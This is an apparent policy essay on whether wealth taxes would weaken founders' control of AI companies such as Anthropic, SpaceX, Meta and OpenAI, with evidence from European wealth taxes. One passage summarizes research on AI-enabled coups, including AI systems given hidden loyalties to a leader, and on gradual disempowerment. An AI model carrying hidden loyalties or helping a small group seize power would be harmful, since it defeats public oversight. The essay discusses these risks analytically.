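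Inheritance taxes would shrink the largest fortunes most slowly. The top federal estate tax rate of 40% is much higher than any annual rate in the bills, but it applies only once, when the owner dies. The economist James Poterba, cited by Kopczuk, suggested comparing the two by multiplying the estate tax rate by the owner's chance of dying in a given year. For someone with a 1% chance, a 40% estate tax is equivalent to an annual wealth tax of about 0.4%. Even a 100% estate tax would be equivalent to only 1%, and it would leave the founder in the table with the whole fortune for 40 years.

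An annual tax of 5% takes more than 13 years to reduce a fortune to half of what it would have been untaxed, which a one-time 50% levy does immediately. A government could also halve the largest fortunes with a one-time levy, then charge the break-even annual rate, 6.5% in this example, to keep them at $10 billion. The reduction would be quick and lasting, but people building the next fortunes would have good reason to expect another levy.

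## Whether a wealth tax reaches control of AI companies

A wealth tax can shrink a founder's fortune without weakening his control of the company. Control rights, the powers to vote on or direct a company's decisions, usually come with shares, but a company's charter can separate the two, and the charters of several leading AI companies do. How much control a wealth tax would remove therefore depends on those charters as well as the tax rate.

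### How founders keep control with few shares

In a company with one vote per share, a founder who sells a tenth of his stock to pay a tax loses a tenth of his votes. Dual-class shares weaken this link by giving the founder's stock more votes, usually ten per share. A special voting share removes it, because it carries a fixed percentage of the vote no matter how many other shares exist. Companies can also let a trust or a nonprofit foundation choose the directors, and the people who run that body may own no stock.

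In 2025, 41% of companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

### Anthropic's two special shares

Anthropic sold Class A shares, which carry one vote each, to the public. The founders own Class A shares too, but their control comes from a single Class F share held by a company called the Founder LLC. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its listing, that share has 50.1% of the vote on matters put to shareholders generally and no claim on profits. Issuing more Class A stock can't dilute that vote.

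The LLC has seven members, and any four of them can decide how to vote the share (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and whom people often call a co-founder, isn't a member, so he has no part in the controlling vote, however rich he is.

The founders don't control the whole board. The general vote elects three of the seven directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four through its special Class T share (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Existing trustees choose new ones, and Anthropic intends all of them to be financially disinterested. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI 2026). The executives, led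 by two of the founders, handle both under the board's supervision.

Outsiders can't easily tell who would win a serious dispute. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a blog post written shortly before Anthropic filed its S-1, loops (2026) found nothing in the charter of the time that let other shareholders override the trust, but the trust's agreement isn't public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the founders to largely run the company as long as they hold the Class F share.

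A wealth tax would barely affect the two special shares. The trustees' power doesn't depend on their personal wealth, and the Class F share pays nothing, so an assessor would have little basis for valuing it highly. Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic's stock but have no general vote, because they hold a nonvoting class.

### Why a 10% tax would take 37 years

Founders stay in the LLC as long as they each keep at least 2% of the Class A shares they held at the listing, according to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. For a founder with 239 million shares, the minimum is about 4.8 million, worth roughly $400 million at the offer price. The founders could give away the 80% they have pledged and still have ten times as many shares as they need to stay in the LLC.

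Suppose such a founder owes a 10% wealth tax every year and pays it only by selling these shares. After t years he has kept this fraction of them:

0.9^t

After 37 years he has 2.03%, and the next tax payment takes him below the minimum. The share price doesn't affect this timeline, because if the price doubles, the tax bill doubles too, and selling a tenth of his shares still covers it. A tax exemption would lengthen the 37 years a little, and paying with borrowed money or other savings could lengthen them a lot.

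The founders would keep their majority until around 2063. The Class F share disappears only after the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, and because their stakes are nearly equal, the tax would push them all below the minimum at about the same time. The Class A shareholders would then have the whole general vote. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would also split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, making it harder for outsiders to replace the directors quickly.

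Even Piketty's 90% tax on wealth above $1 billion might not end the founders' control. At the offer price, $1 billion buys 12 million Anthropic shares, about 5% of what each founder held at the listing. A founder left with $1 billion in shares would remain in the LLC unless the share price rose above roughly $209, so a tax could take almost all of the founders' money without reducing their controlling vote. Robeyns's $10 million limit would remove all seven founders from the LLC, since it would leave each with about 0.05% of their original shares.

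### SpaceX, Meta and OpenAI

SpaceX became an AI company in February 2026, when it acquired xAI, Musk's AI developer. SpaceX's Class B shares carry ten votes each. Before the listing, Musk owned 12.3% of the Class A shares and 93.6% of Class B, which gave him 85.1% of the votes (investingLive, 2026). JBizNews' *Going Public, Staying in Command* (2026) puts his share after the listing at more than 82%. Investors who objected to the plan estimated that he would have 79% of the votes with 42% of the equity. They also complained that only Class B shareholders can remove him, so his removal would require his own vote (Fortune, 2026).

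Class B shareholders also elect a majority of SpaceX's board. Musk controls that election as long as he has most of the Class B votes, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Other people held 6.4% of Class B. If his shares convert to ordinary shares when sold, as such stock usually does, he could sell about 93% of his Class B holding and still choose most of the directors. An annual 10% tax would take about 25 years to reduce his holding that far, and longer if he sold Tesla stock first.

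Meta's structure is more vulnerable. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists 2.196 billion Class A shares with one vote each and 342 million Class B shares with ten. Class B therefore makes up 13.5% of the shares and 61% of the votes, and Zuckerberg holds nearly all of it. If he sold a third of his shares and they converted to Class A, he would lose his majority. A 10% tax would bring him to that point in about four years, though he would probably still win most shareholder votes with 49%, because some shareholders never vote.

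A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI. When the company reorganized in October 2025, the foundation received about 26% of the business and the power to appoint and remove all of the company's directors. Altman owned no equity in the company at the time. He is rich from other investments, but a tax on them would not have changed who appointed OpenAI's board.

The table shows roughly how long an annual tax would take to end each form of control, assuming that owners pay only by selling the relevant shares and that companies neither issue nor buy back stock.

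| Company | What would end the control | 2% tax | 5% tax | 10% tax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Zuckerberg loses his majority of the votes | 19 years | 8 years | 4 years |
| SpaceX | Musk loses his majority of Class B | 133 years | 52 years | 25 years |
| Anthropic | Founders fall to 2% of their original shares | 194 years | 76 years | 37 years |
| OpenAI | The foundation gives up its right to appoint directors | No effect | No effect | No effect |

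A steep annual tax could therefore weaken one founder's control of a major AI company within a few years, but not the other founders' control of theirs. It might also have less effect on the next company, because founders who expected such a tax would have a strong reason to ask for a special voting share like Anthropic's before going public.

### Taxes and rules aimed at votes

A government that wants to reduce founders' control could collect the tax in voting shares. If Zuckerberg handed over a tenth of his Class B stock each year and the shares kept their ten votes each, he would lose his majority after two payments rather than four. But the government would hold those votes, which raises the same worries about political influence over companies as a public fund does.

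The choice of shares would matter even more at Anthropic. Senator Sanders's bill would make AI companies hand over stock in proportion to their existing share classes. Taken literally, that would mean a second Class F share and a second Class T share, so the public fund would match the founders and the trust vote for vote. If Anthropic could pay entirely in new Class A shares, the fund might own half the company but could not outvote the founders on anything, because all Class A shares together are capped at 49.9% of the general vote.

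An expiry date for super-voting stock would remove the extra votes without a tax. A shareholder proposal at Meta, published in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, asked the board to move to one vote per share within about seven years. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large investors, recommends the same period. The proposal's sponsors claimed support from 84% of outside shareholders in 2024, according to PRI.

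But support from outside shareholders isn't enough. In 2026 a proposal on Meta's dual-class structure received 26.5% of the vote, according to *Meta AGM Results*. Zuckerberg had about 3.42 billion votes, more than everyone else combined. If he cast them all against it, at least two-thirds of the other votes must have been in favor. A controlling founder can veto the reform that would end his control, so the law would probably have to impose an expiry date.

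American regulators have limited power to restrict unequal shareholder voting rights. In 1990 a federal appeals court struck down a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that did so, because Congress had not given the agency that authority. Congress could grant it, and the states whose laws govern the companies, such as Delaware for Anthropic and Texas for SpaceX, could impose restrictions themselves. But states compete to attract companies, so they have little reason to act first.

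A seven-year limit on the Class F share would end the founders' majority at Anthropic 30 years sooner than a 10% wealth tax would. Their votes would go to other shareholders, while the trust would still elect most of the directors. These shareholders and directors might run the company better or worse than the founders, but they would be no more accountable to the electorate.

California's Proposition 40 took another approach and counted votes when measuring some people's wealth. For interests that carried voting rights, its text presumed that the taxpayer owned at least as large a percentage of the business as he had of the votes. A founder with 3% of a company's value and 30% of its votes would be taxed as if he owned 30%. The effective rate on his actual holding would be:

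5% × (30 ÷ 3) = 50%

Opponents warned that this could cost Google's founders half of their stock. Supporters replied that the presumption was meant for private companies, whose shares have no market price, and that owners could submit an appraisal if the formula overstated their holdings. Opponents remained worried because super-voting shares seldom trade on an exchange, even when a company's ordinary shares do.

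The supporters' reading makes more sense if the rule is a way to value private companies, but it leaves the rule a weak check on control, because an owner who can escape the presumption with an appraisal has no reason to give up votes. A stricter rule would give him a reason. If it treated each member of Anthropic's LLC as owning a seventh of the LLC's 50.1% vote, each would owe tax on about $86 billion of the $1.2 trillion company. A 5% levy would come to $4.3 billion, more than a fifth of a founder's stake at the offer price. The founders could avoid most of that bill by giving up the Class F share.

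Such a tax would fall on paper wealth that its owners could never spend, and courts might object. It would also not affect control of OpenAI, where a foundation holds the voting power. But it targets control more directly than an ordinary wealth tax, since a founder could reduce his bill by giving up power while keeping his money.

### Power without a fortune

People who run leading AI companies control far more money than they own. Anthropic has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Zinner. That is slightly more than Musk's whole fortune on 1 December, and more than six times what the seven founders' shares were worth at the offer price. Because investors and customers supply this money, a wealth tax would leave the company's spending power mostly intact. It could still matter to someone who wanted to start a rival company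 without first persuading investors, which only a very rich person can do.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe how a small group might use advanced AI to take control of a country. Past coups needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and their refusal could stop one. The authors fear that AI systems could do enough of that work to make such cooperation unnecessary. They discuss three routes:

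- A political, military or corporate leader could replace people who might refuse orders with AI systems loyal to him.
- Someone involved in building AI systems could give them hidden loyalties that remain after other institutions adopt them.
- A small group could gain a decisive advantage by keeping the most capable systems to itself.

None of these routes requires a personal fortune. A head of government with modest savings could follow the first, and a senior employee at an AI company might be able to follow the second. The proposed safeguards, such as independent checks for hidden loyalties and wider access to powerful systems, also target AI systems and the institutions that use them. The argument is a forecast about systems much more capable and more widely trusted with authority than those of 2025, so we can't infer from it how likely such a coup is. It does imply that a country could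 tax away every great fortune and still be exposed to a coup.

Wealth might still help someone reach a position from which they could stage a coup. Musk's money helped him start xAI, and his donations preceded his role in the Trump administration. A wealth tax could make it harder for others to reach such a position this way, but it would do little about people who already hold one.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose power even if nobody tried to take it. They extend the worry about workers' bargaining power to other roles in which governments and companies depend on people, such as customers, taxpayers and soldiers. Competition would push each company and country to hand more of these roles to AI, even if most of their leaders disliked the result. Eventually the rich might lose control too, because owners who let AI systems make their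 decisions may not be able to follow or correct those decisions.

Taxing AI fortunes could make part of this problem worse. A government that now depends on income taxes from tens of millions of workers has a strong interest in keeping them employed and reasonably content. If it relied on a few hundred AI shareholders instead, it would have more reason to protect their companies and would need everyone else less, much as some oil-rich states can ignore their citizens.

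## Whether founders of mission-driven AI labs should keep control

Founders who started an AI company to make the technology safer can argue, as other billionaires can't, that a wealth tax would put everyone else in more danger if it made them lose control of the company. Anthropic is the main example. According to former employees interviewed in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), the company's seven founders left OpenAI largely because they thought OpenAI's leaders neglected safety and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology.

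### The objection

The argument has four steps:

1. Building AI safely sometimes means giving up money, for instance by delaying a model.
2. Ordinary shareholders would resist this, so people committed to safety need control.
3. A wealth tax forces those people to sell shares, and they lose control.
4. The buyers are investors who want returns, or rivals who care less about risk.

Opponents of California's billionaire tax argued the third step for technology founders in general. Palmer Luckey, who co-founded the defense company Anduril, said founders would have to sell big pieces of their companies (Fortune, 2026). Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, warned in *California's Tech Industry Kill Switch* that the tax would make founders "go bankrupt or surrender control of their companies." He was mostly worried about the rule that counted votes as ownership.

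None of them was defending AI safety. Dario Amodei has come closer to supplying the missing premise, although he wants higher taxes on AI wealth. In a reply reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he describes a "race to the top" in which a responsible company raises standards for the whole industry. He thinks this is "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier." If he is right, it matters a great deal who controls that company.

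### Does the tax force founders to give up votes?

Founders often have little cash, so many would have to sell shares. Dylan Field, who runs the design software company Figma, complained that they couldn't pay California in stock and might owe capital gains tax on top, according to Fortune (2025). His second point makes the sale larger than the tax:

share of holding sold = wealth tax rate ÷ (1 − capital gains tax rate)

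A founder would have to sell 7.9% of his stock to pay a 5% wealth tax if his shares cost him almost nothing and he pays 37% on the gain, roughly the top combined federal and California rate. The Tax Foundation adds that heavy selling could push the price down after the state had fixed the taxable value. If the price fell by a fifth, he would have to sell almost 10%.

In a company with one vote per share, selling stock can end a founder's majority. A founder with 52% of the votes who sold 7.9% of his stock would be left with 48%. The objection is correct in his case, and also for a founder who has a narrow majority through dual-class shares.

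The claim that a wealth tax would take control away from founders is wrong about Anthropic for at least the next two decades. A 10% wealth tax would take 37 years to end the founders' majority there, or 23 years with capital gains tax included. The claim also doesn't apply to Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whom the Tax Foundation describes as a rare founder without extra votes. He has 3.8% of the stock and 3.8% of the votes, so he already depends on other shareholders to keep him in charge.

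### Who would buy the shares?

Under a 10% tax, Anthropic's founders would sell about 265 million shares in the first year, or 1.6% of the company. The same kinds of investors who would buy those shares bought nearly a billion in the stock market listing, about as many as the founders would sell in five years of the tax. If the listing was compatible with the company's mission, the tax probably would be too.

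The buyers would also get very little say, because the founders' special share outvotes all the public shares combined. Google, which builds the rival Gemini models, already has a large nonvoting stake, which shows that a company can take a competitor's money without giving it control.

Not all investors care less about safety than founders do. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of Anthropic's first backers, has worried publicly that the company and AI generally are advancing too quickly for society to control. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes his statement that he and his wife invested to promote safety. He seems more cautious than the people he funded, but he is hardly typical, and most buyers of a trillion-dollar stock presumably want returns.

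### How Anthropic's founders have used their control

Amodei defends the company by citing decisions that cost it money: supporting California's AI safety law (SB 53), adopting strict safeguards against biological weapons, delaying the Mythos model, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Lichtenberg reports that the company has also given about 5% of its stock, worth $70 billion at the offer price, to a Public Benefit Fund. The size of that gift suggests it was not made just for appearances.

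Independent graders gave Anthropic the highest score in the 2026 AI Safety Index, but it was only a C+, while xAI got an F, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Musk has more control over xAI's parent company than any founder has over Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks Meta, which Zuckerberg controls, fourth. Founder-controlled companies therefore have very different safety records, and something other than founder control probably explains Anthropic's better score.

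The most damaging evidence against leaving founders in control is from February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. The pressure seems to have come from competitors, since no wealth tax had been applied to the founders' shares and the public couldn't yet buy any. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes the worry that a company that held back would fall behind, and a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development and faster development encourages everyone to loosen them further.

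This weakens the second step of the objection. Founders who keep control are protected from their shareholders but still face pressure from rivals. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will admit outside evaluators but won't adopt the rest of a plan called Pacing the Frontier unless the whole industry does. He also reads its core business plan as recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build better AI), and thinks the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. On this reading, competition pushes the company in much the same direction as investors demanding returns would.

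Critics also object to Anthropic's political record. Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms prompted Amodei's reply, objected to a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, which would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. He also cited the company's remark that "you can't do safety from second place." Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled both better. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic of trying to weaken New York's RAISE Act and SB 1047, a California safety bill. Amodei answers that Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53, a later California bill, than the one that passed.

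On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized a public statement against the company, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuse it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart, who won a Nobel Prize partly for work on who should control a company when contracts can't cover everything. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good" (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

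A thousand signatures don't prove the charge, and some signers compete with Anthropic or want AI built faster. But many of the signers are people whose approval a safety-focused founder would want. A company spokesperson, responding to critics in general rather than to the statement, told Nolan that "we remain true to our vision" and repeated the argument about a race to the top.

### OpenAI's board and its limits

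OpenAI tried giving control to people with no financial stake. In November 2023 its nonprofit board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Many of those employees were weeks away from a chance to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

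Altman held no equity in OpenAI, yet he prevailed over a board that had every legal power it needed to remove him, because the staff and the main supplier of computing could go elsewhere. Votes may therefore matter less than both sides of the tax debate assume. A founder might stay in charge after losing his majority because the staff wanted him. Even with a majority, he might be unable to impose a costly pause if his staff would rather work for a competitor.

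In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. It gave up that plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and the nonprofit kept control when the company restructured that October. Delaware's attorney general also insisted that directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, in decisions about safety and security. Public officials rather than founders secured that condition, using their legal authority to supervise charities.

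### Good intentions and unaccountable power

A republican in Pettit's sense would object to the founders' control even if every decision they had made were admirable, because everyone else would still depend on seven people continuing to decide well. Anthropic's founders should understand this objection, since they left OpenAI rather than rely on leaders they didn't trust. Amodei accepts part of it, and told Calvin that "strong antibodies against corporate power are a healthy feature of a free society."

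Anthropic has two internal checks, but neither lets the public overrule the company. The first is its status as a public benefit corporation, which requires directors to balance shareholders' interests with those of people the company affects and its public purpose, as Popular AI explains. In Delaware, though, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce that duty. The second is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members choose their own successors. The four current members are a global health executive, a national security expert, a former central banker and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

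The founders can reply that the alternatives are worse, and they can cite the American government's conduct in 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tried to punish Anthropic for asking that AI not make decisions to kill on its own, according to Techdirt's *Anthropic stories*. Days later, Altman told OpenAI's staff that they "don't get to weigh in" on military operations. In June the Trump administration forced Anthropic to shut down two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic’s Models Are Offline* (2026) attributes the shutdown to an old grudge of the president's. Techdirt is an opinionated blog, but a company without determined owners might well have given in to the Pentagon sooner.

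This is a good argument against letting a president run AI companies, and Pettit would agree, because officials acting on a grudge dominate people too. It is a much weaker argument against general laws that courts can review. A law that made every lab slow down would even solve the founders' own problem, because it would remove the fear of falling behind, which is the reason Anthropic gives for not slowing down alone.

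### The dilemma

One objection to a wealth tax is that it would harm a lab's mission by taking control away from the founders. This objection fails if the founders keep control after paying the tax, because the mission loses only their money. But the tax then doesn't check their control of the lab, and its supporters have to defend it by its effect on campaign donations, purchases of media companies and other uses of a private fortune. If the tax does remove the founders' control, it works as a check, and its supporters have to answer the objection on its merits.

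The objection that founders need control to protect humanity from AI is most plausible from those who have little need to make it. Anthropic has the most credible safety mission and is among the companies best protected from the tax. Meta is more exposed, but Zuckerberg doesn't claim to need control for that purpose, so he can't plausibly make the objection.

A young safety-focused lab with one vote per share would be the exception, because its founders might lose their majority after one or two tax payments, before they had the bargaining power to demand a special voting share. Exempting them would still be a mistake. Every founder would then have a reason to claim a mission, and a tax office cannot judge which claims are sincere.

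### Deferral, non-voting shares and foundations

Several designs would let founders pay without handing votes to strangers.

| Design | Founder's votes | Founder's fortune | Who gains control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deferral until sale | Kept | Shrinks only when he sells | Nobody |
| Payment in non-voting shares | Kept while he has such shares to give | Shrinks every year | Nobody |
| Foundation ownership | Given up | Shrinks at once | The foundation's board |

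Under California's tax, founders with mostly private stock could open a deferral account and pay 5% when they eventually sold, according to David Gamage, a law professor who helped draft it. "If your startup fails, you pay nothing," he explains in *Why Silicon Valley is really talking about fleeing California*. The tax's drafters called fears of forced sales "absurd" in a letter quoted in OccupySF's *The architects of California’s wealth tax idea want to clarify some things*. Deferral is sensible for a one-time levy on hard-to-value startups. But if a 5% tax were annual, the state's claim would reach 40% of the stock after ten years, while the founder kept voting all of it and could borrow against the rest. Deferral would then widen the gap between what the founder owned and what he controlled.

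Letting founders pay the tax in non-voting shares would address Field's complaint and still shrink their fortunes as planned. Facebook planned to issue such shares in 2016, two for every existing share, so that Zuckerberg could give away most of his wealth and keep his votes. It dropped the plan in 2017 after shareholders sued. With that structure, a founder could pay a 10% tax for ten years without losing any votes. This would address concerns about what founders do with their money, but not about what they do with their companies.

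Foundation ownership is the only one of the three that takes control from the founder without giving it to ordinary investors. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark holds about 28% of the drugmaker's capital but 77% of its votes. In 2025 the company's chair and six other directors left after a disagreement with the foundation, whereas OpenAI's board had backed down within a week. American tax law makes this design harder to copy, since it generally stops a private foundation and its insiders from together holding more than 20% of a company's voting stock. Founders could also fill the foundation's board with friends. A legislature that wanted to use this design as a check on power would have to regulate who appoints the board and give someone outside the company the right to sue when the board neglects the foundation's purpose.

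## Effects on entrepreneurship, investment and innovation

Even if founders could pay a wealth tax and keep their votes, the tax might make the country poorer. The usual objection, which is central to the Cato Institute's *Failures of Wealth Taxation*, is that wealth is savings and businesses need savings to invest. On this view, the lost investment would eventually hurt ordinary workers by lowering productivity and reducing innovation. Economists have tested parts of this claim in European countries with wealth taxes of about 1% or 2%. Those taxes had large effects on how much wealth people reported, but smaller and sometimes positive effects on saving and employment.

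### How the tax could discourage founders and investors

A wealth tax makes founding a company less rewarding. If a founder's shares would otherwise grow by 12% a year, a 2% tax cuts the growth to 9.8%, and someone choosing between a startup and a well-paid job might take the job. Selling shares every year to pay the tax would also shrink founders' stakes, perhaps giving them less reason to work hard for the company. The owner of a family firm may have no outside buyer for his shares, so he may pay the tax by taking a bigger dividend, using cash that the firm could have spent on equipment or staff.

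A wealth tax could raise or lower saving. It lowers the reward for saving, which gives people a reason to spend now (the substitution effect). But it also makes them poorer, so someone who wants a certain sum at retirement has to save more (the income effect). Which effect is larger can't be determined from theory alone.

### "Use it or lose it"

A wealth tax could make an economy more productive if it replaced a tax on investment income. *Use It or Lose It* (Guvenen, Kambourov and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two brothers who each have $100 million. Fredo is bad at business and earns nothing on his money, while Michael earns 20%. The government needs $5 million. If it taxes investment income, Michael pays the full amount, at a rate of 25%, because Fredo has no income. If it taxes wealth at 2.5%, each brother pays $2.5 million. Michael then has more to invest at 20%, and Fredo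 gradually loses capital he wasn't using well.

In one model of the American economy, replacing the tax on investment income with a flat wealth tax that raises the same revenue benefits people as much as a 7% increase in consumption every year. The best wealth tax rate in the model is about 3%. At that rate the total amount of capital hardly changes, and most of the gain comes from better entrepreneurs controlling more of it.

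Guvenen and his co-authors caution against applying their results directly to proposals to tax billionaires. Their tax replaces an existing one, and it applies broadly, not only to the very rich. It also falls on a firm's book value, the value of its assets in its accounts, rather than its market value, which is what investors would pay for it. The last difference matters a lot for AI companies, whose share prices depend heavily on expected future profits. Suppose investors would pay $400 million for Michael's business because of its prospects, and $100 million for Fredo's. A 1% tax on market value would raise the same $5 million, but Michael would pay $4 million of it.

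| | Income tax of 25% | Wealth tax of 2.5% on book value | Wealth tax of 1% on market value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fredo pays | $0 | $2.5 million | $1 million |
| Michael pays | $5 million | $2.5 million | $4 million |
| Fredo's assets afterward | $100 million | $97.5 million | $99 million |
| Michael's assets afterward | $115 million | $117.5 million | $116 million |

In this example, the tax on book value improves the economy by letting the more successful brother, Michael, get richer faster. An AI founder resembles Michael much more than Fredo, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the tax to limit political power. *Wealth Tax, Entrepreneurship, and the Legal Form of Business Organization* (Di Nola, Scholl and Wang, 2026) finds a similar conflict in a different model. A flat wealth tax made people better off overall but didn't reduce wealth inequality. A progressive tax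 reduced inequality but could leave people worse off overall, because it discouraged entrepreneurial investment more. A tax that starts at $1 billion is very progressive, so its supporters can't claim it would bring the "use it or lose it" gains.

### Danish and Swiss fortunes

Denmark provides some of the best evidence on how rich people respond. Until the late 1980s it taxed roughly the richest 2% of households at a top rate of 2.2%, and in 1989 the government cut the rate to 1%. Jakobsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Wealth Taxation and Wealth Accumulation*, studied the reform with two comparisons:

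- The reform doubled the exemption for married couples, so they compared couples who no longer owed the tax with single people who had similar wealth.
- A ceiling on total taxes meant that some of the very rich already owed nothing on an extra krone of wealth. They compared these people with others in the top 1% who benefited from the cut.

After eight years, the reform had raised taxable wealth by 19% among the couples and by 31% among the very rich. A model fitted to these results predicted increases of 30% and 65% after 30 years.

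The effects are large partly because the tax was heavier than it sounds. If an investment earned 4.4% a year, a 2.2% tax took half the return. Paying less tax would have made people richer even if they hadn't changed their behavior, but this explains only a tenth of the increase among the couples and a fifth among the very rich. The rest could be extra saving, less tax avoidance or both, and Jakobsen and her co-authors couldn't separate the two. They also couldn't measure the effect on people who hoped to become rich, such as future founders.

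*Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes* (Brülhart, Gruber and colleagues, 2022) collected estimates of how much taxable wealth rises when the wealth tax rate is cut by one percentage point.

| Place | Increase in taxable wealth | Time after the cut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sweden | 0.3% | Not applicable |
| Colombia | 0.6% to 2% | 1 year |
| Netherlands | 14% | 4 years |
| Denmark, richest 1% | 25% | 8 years |
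| Catalonia, Spain | 32% | 4 years |
| Switzerland | 43% | 5 years |

The Swedish and Colombian studies counted people who reported wealth just below a tax threshold, a method that probably misses slower responses. The Swiss figure is high because taxpayers report their own financial assets and banks don't send the tax office records to check them against.

Brülhart and his co-authors could look more closely at the canton of Lucerne, which halved its wealth tax in 2009 while neighboring Bern cut its tax by only about 14%. Reported wealth rose so much in Lucerne that a cut of a full percentage point would have raised it by 187%. They divided the increase by cause:

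- About 49% was financial wealth reported by people who hadn't moved, most plausibly because they had been hiding it.
- About 24% came from rich people moving to the canton.
- About 21% came from rising house prices.
- At most 6% came from saving, including the money people kept because the tax was lower.

Saving therefore explains no more than 11 of the 187 percentage points. A government that loses taxable wealth through hiding or moving loses revenue, but the factories and companies still exist. AI founders would find it hard to hide millions of shares in a listed company, so the Swiss results probably overstate how much a tax would reduce the wealth they report.

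### Norwegian households that saved more

Norway is a better place to study saving, because banks and other institutions report most financial wealth directly to the tax office. In 2010 the government began valuing homes with a formula that could give similar houses on opposite sides of a boundary between areas very different tax values. Ring (2024), in *Wealth Taxation and Household Saving*, compared the owners of such houses. For each extra krone of wealth tax, households increased their yearly financial saving by 3.76 kroner, after subtracting new debt. They also earned 2.37 kroner more after tax, largely by retiring later.

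Ring's study is strong evidence that a tax of about 1% doesn't have to reduce saving. But the average household in his sample was close to retirement and may have wanted to protect its standard of living. A founder with $20 billion would owe about $2 billion a year under a 10% tax. He couldn't earn that by working a few years longer, and he wouldn't need to replace it to live well. Ring also found that a higher tax on each additional krone, considered separately, reduced saving slightly. This effect may be a better guide to how billionaires would respond, since they don't need to save for old age.

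### Norwegian family firms

Two studies of Norwegian firms appear to contradict each other. *Illiquid Owners and Firm Behavior* (Berzins, Bøhren and Stacescu, 2022) examines firms after the government raised the tax value of their owners' homes by 67% between 2006 and 2010. The increase had nothing to do with the firms, so any change in them probably came from the owners' need for cash. The study measures the average change in firms for each percentage point by which the wealth tax rose relative to an owner's cash and other liquid assets.

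| Measure of the firm | Change in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Payments to the owner, as a share of earnings | +0.54 |
| Cash, as a share of assets | −1.09 |
| Investment | −0.30 |
| Sales growth | −0.45 |
| Return on assets | −0.49 |

Bjørneby, Markussen and Røed, in *An imperfect wealth tax and employment in closely held firms*, found that the wealth tax increased employment. They used reforms from 2007 to 2017 that changed the rate, the threshold and the rules for valuing assets. For each extra krone of tax an owner owed, the owner's firm spent 0.54 to 0.64 kroner more on wages in the same year, and about one krone more two years later. Investment in buildings and machinery didn't change.

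The likely explanation is a flaw in the tax. Norway values private firms from their accounts, which leave out most of the value of trained staff, loyal customers and brands. One estimate cited by Bjørneby and her co-authors put the tax value of unlisted firms 68% below their market value. Owners could therefore reduce their tax by moving money from their bank accounts into their firms and spending it on staff. The homeowners in the other study could not reduce their tax this way, since the tax on their homes rose whatever they did with their firms. Both results can therefore be correct, and both concern small amounts. Bjørneby and her co-authors calculate that returning from the heaviest of these tax regimes to the lightest would eliminate at most 1,300 jobs, less than 0.1% of Norwegian employment.

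Neither mechanism would have much effect on a large AI company. Anthropic's shares have a public price, so a founder couldn't reduce his tax by having the company train more engineers. He could also pay the tax by selling shares to other investors rather than taking cash out of the company through a dividend. Berzins and his co-authors found the strongest effects among small and medium-sized firms whose owners had relatively little wealth, and they suggest raising the threshold. A threshold of $1 billion would exempt all such owners.

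### Owners who left Norway

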